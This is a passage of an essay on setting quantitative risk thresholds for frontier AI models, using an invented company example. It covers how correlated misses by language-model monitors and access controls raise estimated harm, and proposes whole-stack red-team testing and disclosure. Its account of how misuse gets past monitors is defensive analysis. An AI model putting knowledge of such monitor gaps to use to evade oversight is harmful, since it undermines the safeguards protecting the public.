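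In the invented example, the company can find its capability threshold by working backwards from its risk limit, which is 0.5 harms a year at the 95th percentile. If the safeguards fail independently, the estimate reaches that limit when the model gives decisive help in 10% of attempts. If half of the monitor's misses coincide with access failures, the threshold falls to 2.7%. The company's model gives decisive help in 5% of attempts, which is below the first threshold but above the second. The threshold therefore depends on how the safeguards fail together, and a company that doesn't know this can only guess where to set it.

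Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds would make companies treat different dangers consistently, and would make it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. Their main worry is that risk estimates are still very unreliable, and companies would also have an incentive to produce low ones. So they want thresholds to inform decisions without settling them, at least until the estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

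Nuclear regulators in Britain treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. They have to use judgement for risks between these two limits, which are a factor of 100 apart. This arrangement may suit uncertain estimates.

Researchers have taken up the advice more than companies have. Murray and colleagues describe how to translate a general risk limit into a limit for each scenario, and then into the safeguards needed to stay below it. Anterola and colleagues say they follow Koessler and colleagues, and propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards once it can complete the whole simulated network attack. They say this trigger would stand even if their harm estimates changed, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack. Theirs is the fullest application so far, and it uses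 the risk estimate to explain why the threshold matters, but not to decide where it is.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks mentions "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no figure. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found that thresholds were largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Companies have mostly adopted the last part of the advice, capability thresholds, without the first part, which was meant to justify them.

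### Where the comparison with buildings fails

AI developers have far less data than the engineers who calibrated building codes. Jackson and colleagues note that benchmark scores show whether a model has an ability, but not how often people would use it to do harm. Records of cyberattacks seldom indicate whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, it will even become hard to compare them with unaided attackers.

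The models also change faster than anyone can calibrate. The nine cyber scenarios rely partly on a set of hacking problems called Cybench. The best model counted in the study had solved 55% of them. Within a year, by July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out using Cybench for their own threshold because models were solving about 93% of it.

Unlike snow, attackers also adapt. Suppose the company in the invented example halves its monitor's miss rate to 2.5%, and attackers respond by turning to stolen accounts, so that access controls also fail in 80% of the remaining misses. Both safeguards then fail in 2% of attempts, down from 2.5%, so the risk falls by a fifth rather than the half the company expected. Jackson and colleagues say that most risk models describe one attack against one set of defences and leave out this kind of reaction. Modellers could add it, but they would need many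 more inputs that nobody has measured.

The hardest difference to overcome is that the worst harms haven't happened, so there is no record to check an estimate against. If the true rate is 0.025 harms a year, the chance of a year without harm is 97.5%. If the overlap makes the rate 0.125, the chance is still 88%. A year without harm is therefore almost no evidence of which calculation was right. To rule out a rate of 0.125 with 95% confidence, the company would need 24 years without harm, and the model, its safeguards and its attackers would have to stay the same throughout.

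A building also faces a fairly short list of loads. By contrast, participants in the workshop suggested that many AI risk models cover only a fraction of the ways harm could occur, and so give only a lower bound on the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so a committee writing a code for AI would have no settled practice to calibrate against.

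Even without the engineers' data, a developer can follow their order of work, estimating first and adding its margin afterwards. But it can't expect the factors it calibrates today to stay valid, and it should treat its total as a rough way to compare designs, much as engineers do.

### The case for crude margins

Because so much is unknown, a developer might reasonably keep a crude margin at every layer. The invented example gives some support for this. After the safeguards' overlap was discovered, the 95th percentile was 0.92 harms a year. The stacked estimate of 2.5, which had looked absurdly cautious, was still above that figure, while the careful estimate of 0.25 was well below it. A company that stacked its margins would have correctly held the model back.

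Crude margins are also easy to check. An outsider can see that a company doubled a miss rate, but needs expertise to see that it chose a conveniently narrow distribution. Jackson and colleagues report doubts at the workshop about whether detailed models are worthwhile when data are poor, since the detail can create false confidence. They say enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

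The stacked margin covered the overlap only by luck. If each team had doubled its figure instead of using the 95th percentile, the estimate would have been 16 × 0.025, or 0.4 harms a year, and the company would have released a model that exceeded the company's own limit. The size of a stacked margin depends on how many factors the calculation has and how cautious each team is, not on how often the safeguards fail together.

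A developer can measure that overlap without waiting for a catastrophe, because single layers fail often even if whole stacks rarely do. Suppose the company sends 1,000 test attacks through its complete stack and records which layers each one gets past. It should expect about 5 attacks (0.5%) to get past both safeguards if they fail independently, and about 25 (2.5%) with the overlap. The exact 95% intervals for those results are 0.2% to 1.2% and 1.6% to 3.7%, so the company could usually tell the two cases apart with a test of this size. Yang's test of five monitors used only 560 harmful actions, which was enough to show that the language-model judges shared many of their misses.

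Including access controls makes the test more awkward, since testers would have to apply for accounts under false pretences or start from accounts they pretend to have stolen. Testers following a fixed list of attacks also couldn't adapt as real attackers do, so some should be free to look for a route past all the layers together. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a layer.

Some quantities will remain guesses, including the number of attempts and the risk from routes to harm that nobody has thought of. A crude allowance for these is hard to avoid, but the company can add it once, as a separate line in the total, instead of raising the figures it has measured.

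### What each developer would have to publish

Outsiders could check a whole-stack calculation if each developer published a small set of figures for each kind of harm it takes seriously.

| Quantity | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The number of attempts the company caught, and how it estimates the number it missed |
| Model's ability | The success rate without refusals, with the number of tries and the computing budget |
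| Monitors and refusals | The share of test attacks that got past all of them, with an interval, and a count for each combination of layers |
| Access controls | The share of false applicants accepted, the rate of stolen accounts, and how often these coincided with monitor misses |
| Leakage | The results of independent tests of how well the company protects the model from theft |
| Total risk | The median, mean and 95th percentile, with the assumed correlations |
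| Decision | The limit, the single margin, and any allowance for overlooked routes |

Each figure needs a date, the versions of the model and monitors it describes, and the computing budget, because results depend heavily on that budget. In the simulated network attack, giving models ten times the budget improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Most companies already have some of these figures, or could collect them during tests they already run. The access and leakage figures are harder to get. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders would need audit access to check them, and that some of the data may not be public. They also point out that no existing body can enforce a common threshold for all companies. California's law, for instance, penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks.

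Publishing everything would be unwise, since a list of the attacks that got past every layer would guide attackers. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A company could publish the rates and intervals and show the attacks only to auditors. For a company that already tests its monitors one at a time, the easiest addition would be the counts for combinations of monitors. It would have to run the same attacks through all of them and keep the results in one file.
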